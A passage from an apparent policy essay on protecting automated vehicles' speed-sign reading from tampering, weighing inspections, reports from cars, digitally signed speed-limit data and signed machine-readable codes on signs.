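Its main burden is inspection. If only inspectors find altered signs, an altered sign stays up for half the time between inspections on average. That is about 183 days with yearly inspections and about 15 days with monthly inspections, which take twelve times as many visits. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) argues that long exposure is a difficulty for attackers, because physical attacks "often require pre-deployment" and so stay in view on the road for a long time, and covering part of a sign is hard to hide from road users. But the attack it describes uses patches along the edges of the sign, and an inspector looking for unreadable numbers could easily pass such a sign as undamaged.

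Inspectors could carry a camera and run several manufacturers' sign readers on the pictures. That would find misreadings the inspectors cannot see, but only those made by the software they brought. Reports from passing cars, as in clause 4, would cover more software at a lower cost to the authority. If 1,000 cars pass a sign each day and 5% of them send reports, the authority gets about 50 reports on the first day.

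Many of those reports would be false alarms from cars with outdated maps. If only one make of car reports a conflict, its camera is probably misreading a sign that others read correctly, and the report should go to the manufacturer. If several makes report the same number, the sign or the map is wrong, and somebody from the authority needs to look. An attacker could send false reports to waste the authority's time, so the authority should accept reports only from manufacturers.

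### Sending the limit to the car

The authority could also publish its speed limits as data, so that cars don't depend on signs alone. EU countries had until 21 December 2025 to write Directive (EU) 2023/2661 into national law, according to the European Commission. The directive requires them to make certain road data, including speed limits, available digitally, starting with the main trans-European routes. Residential streets come later, although a false limit of 85 would do the most harm there.

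The authority could sign the data digitally, as Mirsky's team recommended for medical scans. This deals with what Gupta and Passerone call a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts and alters a message between its sender and the car. A signature does not prove that the content is right. If a clerk enters 85 instead of 35, or an intruder changes the limit in the authority's database, every car receives a false limit with a valid signature, whereas a vandal with tape can alter only one sign at a time.

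The data also have to be current and matched to the right road. A crew that puts up a temporary 25 sign may not tell the office until the next day. A car on a service road beside a motorway may mistakenly place itself on the motorway and adopt the higher limit, and someone who interferes with satellite signals could cause the same error deliberately. The draft requirement therefore treats the stored limit as one piece of evidence that can't overrule a lower number on a sign.

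Car owners pay part of the cost. The European Commission requires manufacturers that rely on map data to update it at least once a year, free of charge for seven years, after which they may charge a reasonable fee. The system has to remain reliable for at least 14 years. If an owner doesn't pay for updates after the seventh year, the car's map becomes less accurate as speed limits change. Euro NCAP encourages more frequent updates by giving two points to cars that continuously receive speed limit data and one to cars that get updates at least every quarter.

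### Signs that machines can verify

An authority could print a machine-readable code on the sign. A plain code adds little security, because anyone can photograph the code on an 85 sign on a highway and stick a copy on a residential street. The code would have to contain the limit, the location, the direction of travel and an expiry date, all covered by a digital signature. A car on the residential street would then reject the copied code because the location in it would not match the car's.

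An attacker can cover or scratch the code, and the car then has to read the digits as it does now. The car could treat a missing code as suspicious, but that works only when nearly every sign has one. If authorities added codes only as they replaced worn-out signs, and signs lasted ten years, half the signs would still have no code after five years.

Codes would also create a new way for people and automated vehicles to read the same sign differently. People can't read the code, so if a road crew changed the digits but forgot the code, drivers would follow one limit and automated vehicles another, with nothing on the sign to alert either of them. Authorities would have to issue a new code with every change, protect the secret key used to sign the codes, and have a plan for replacing every code in the country if someone stole the key.
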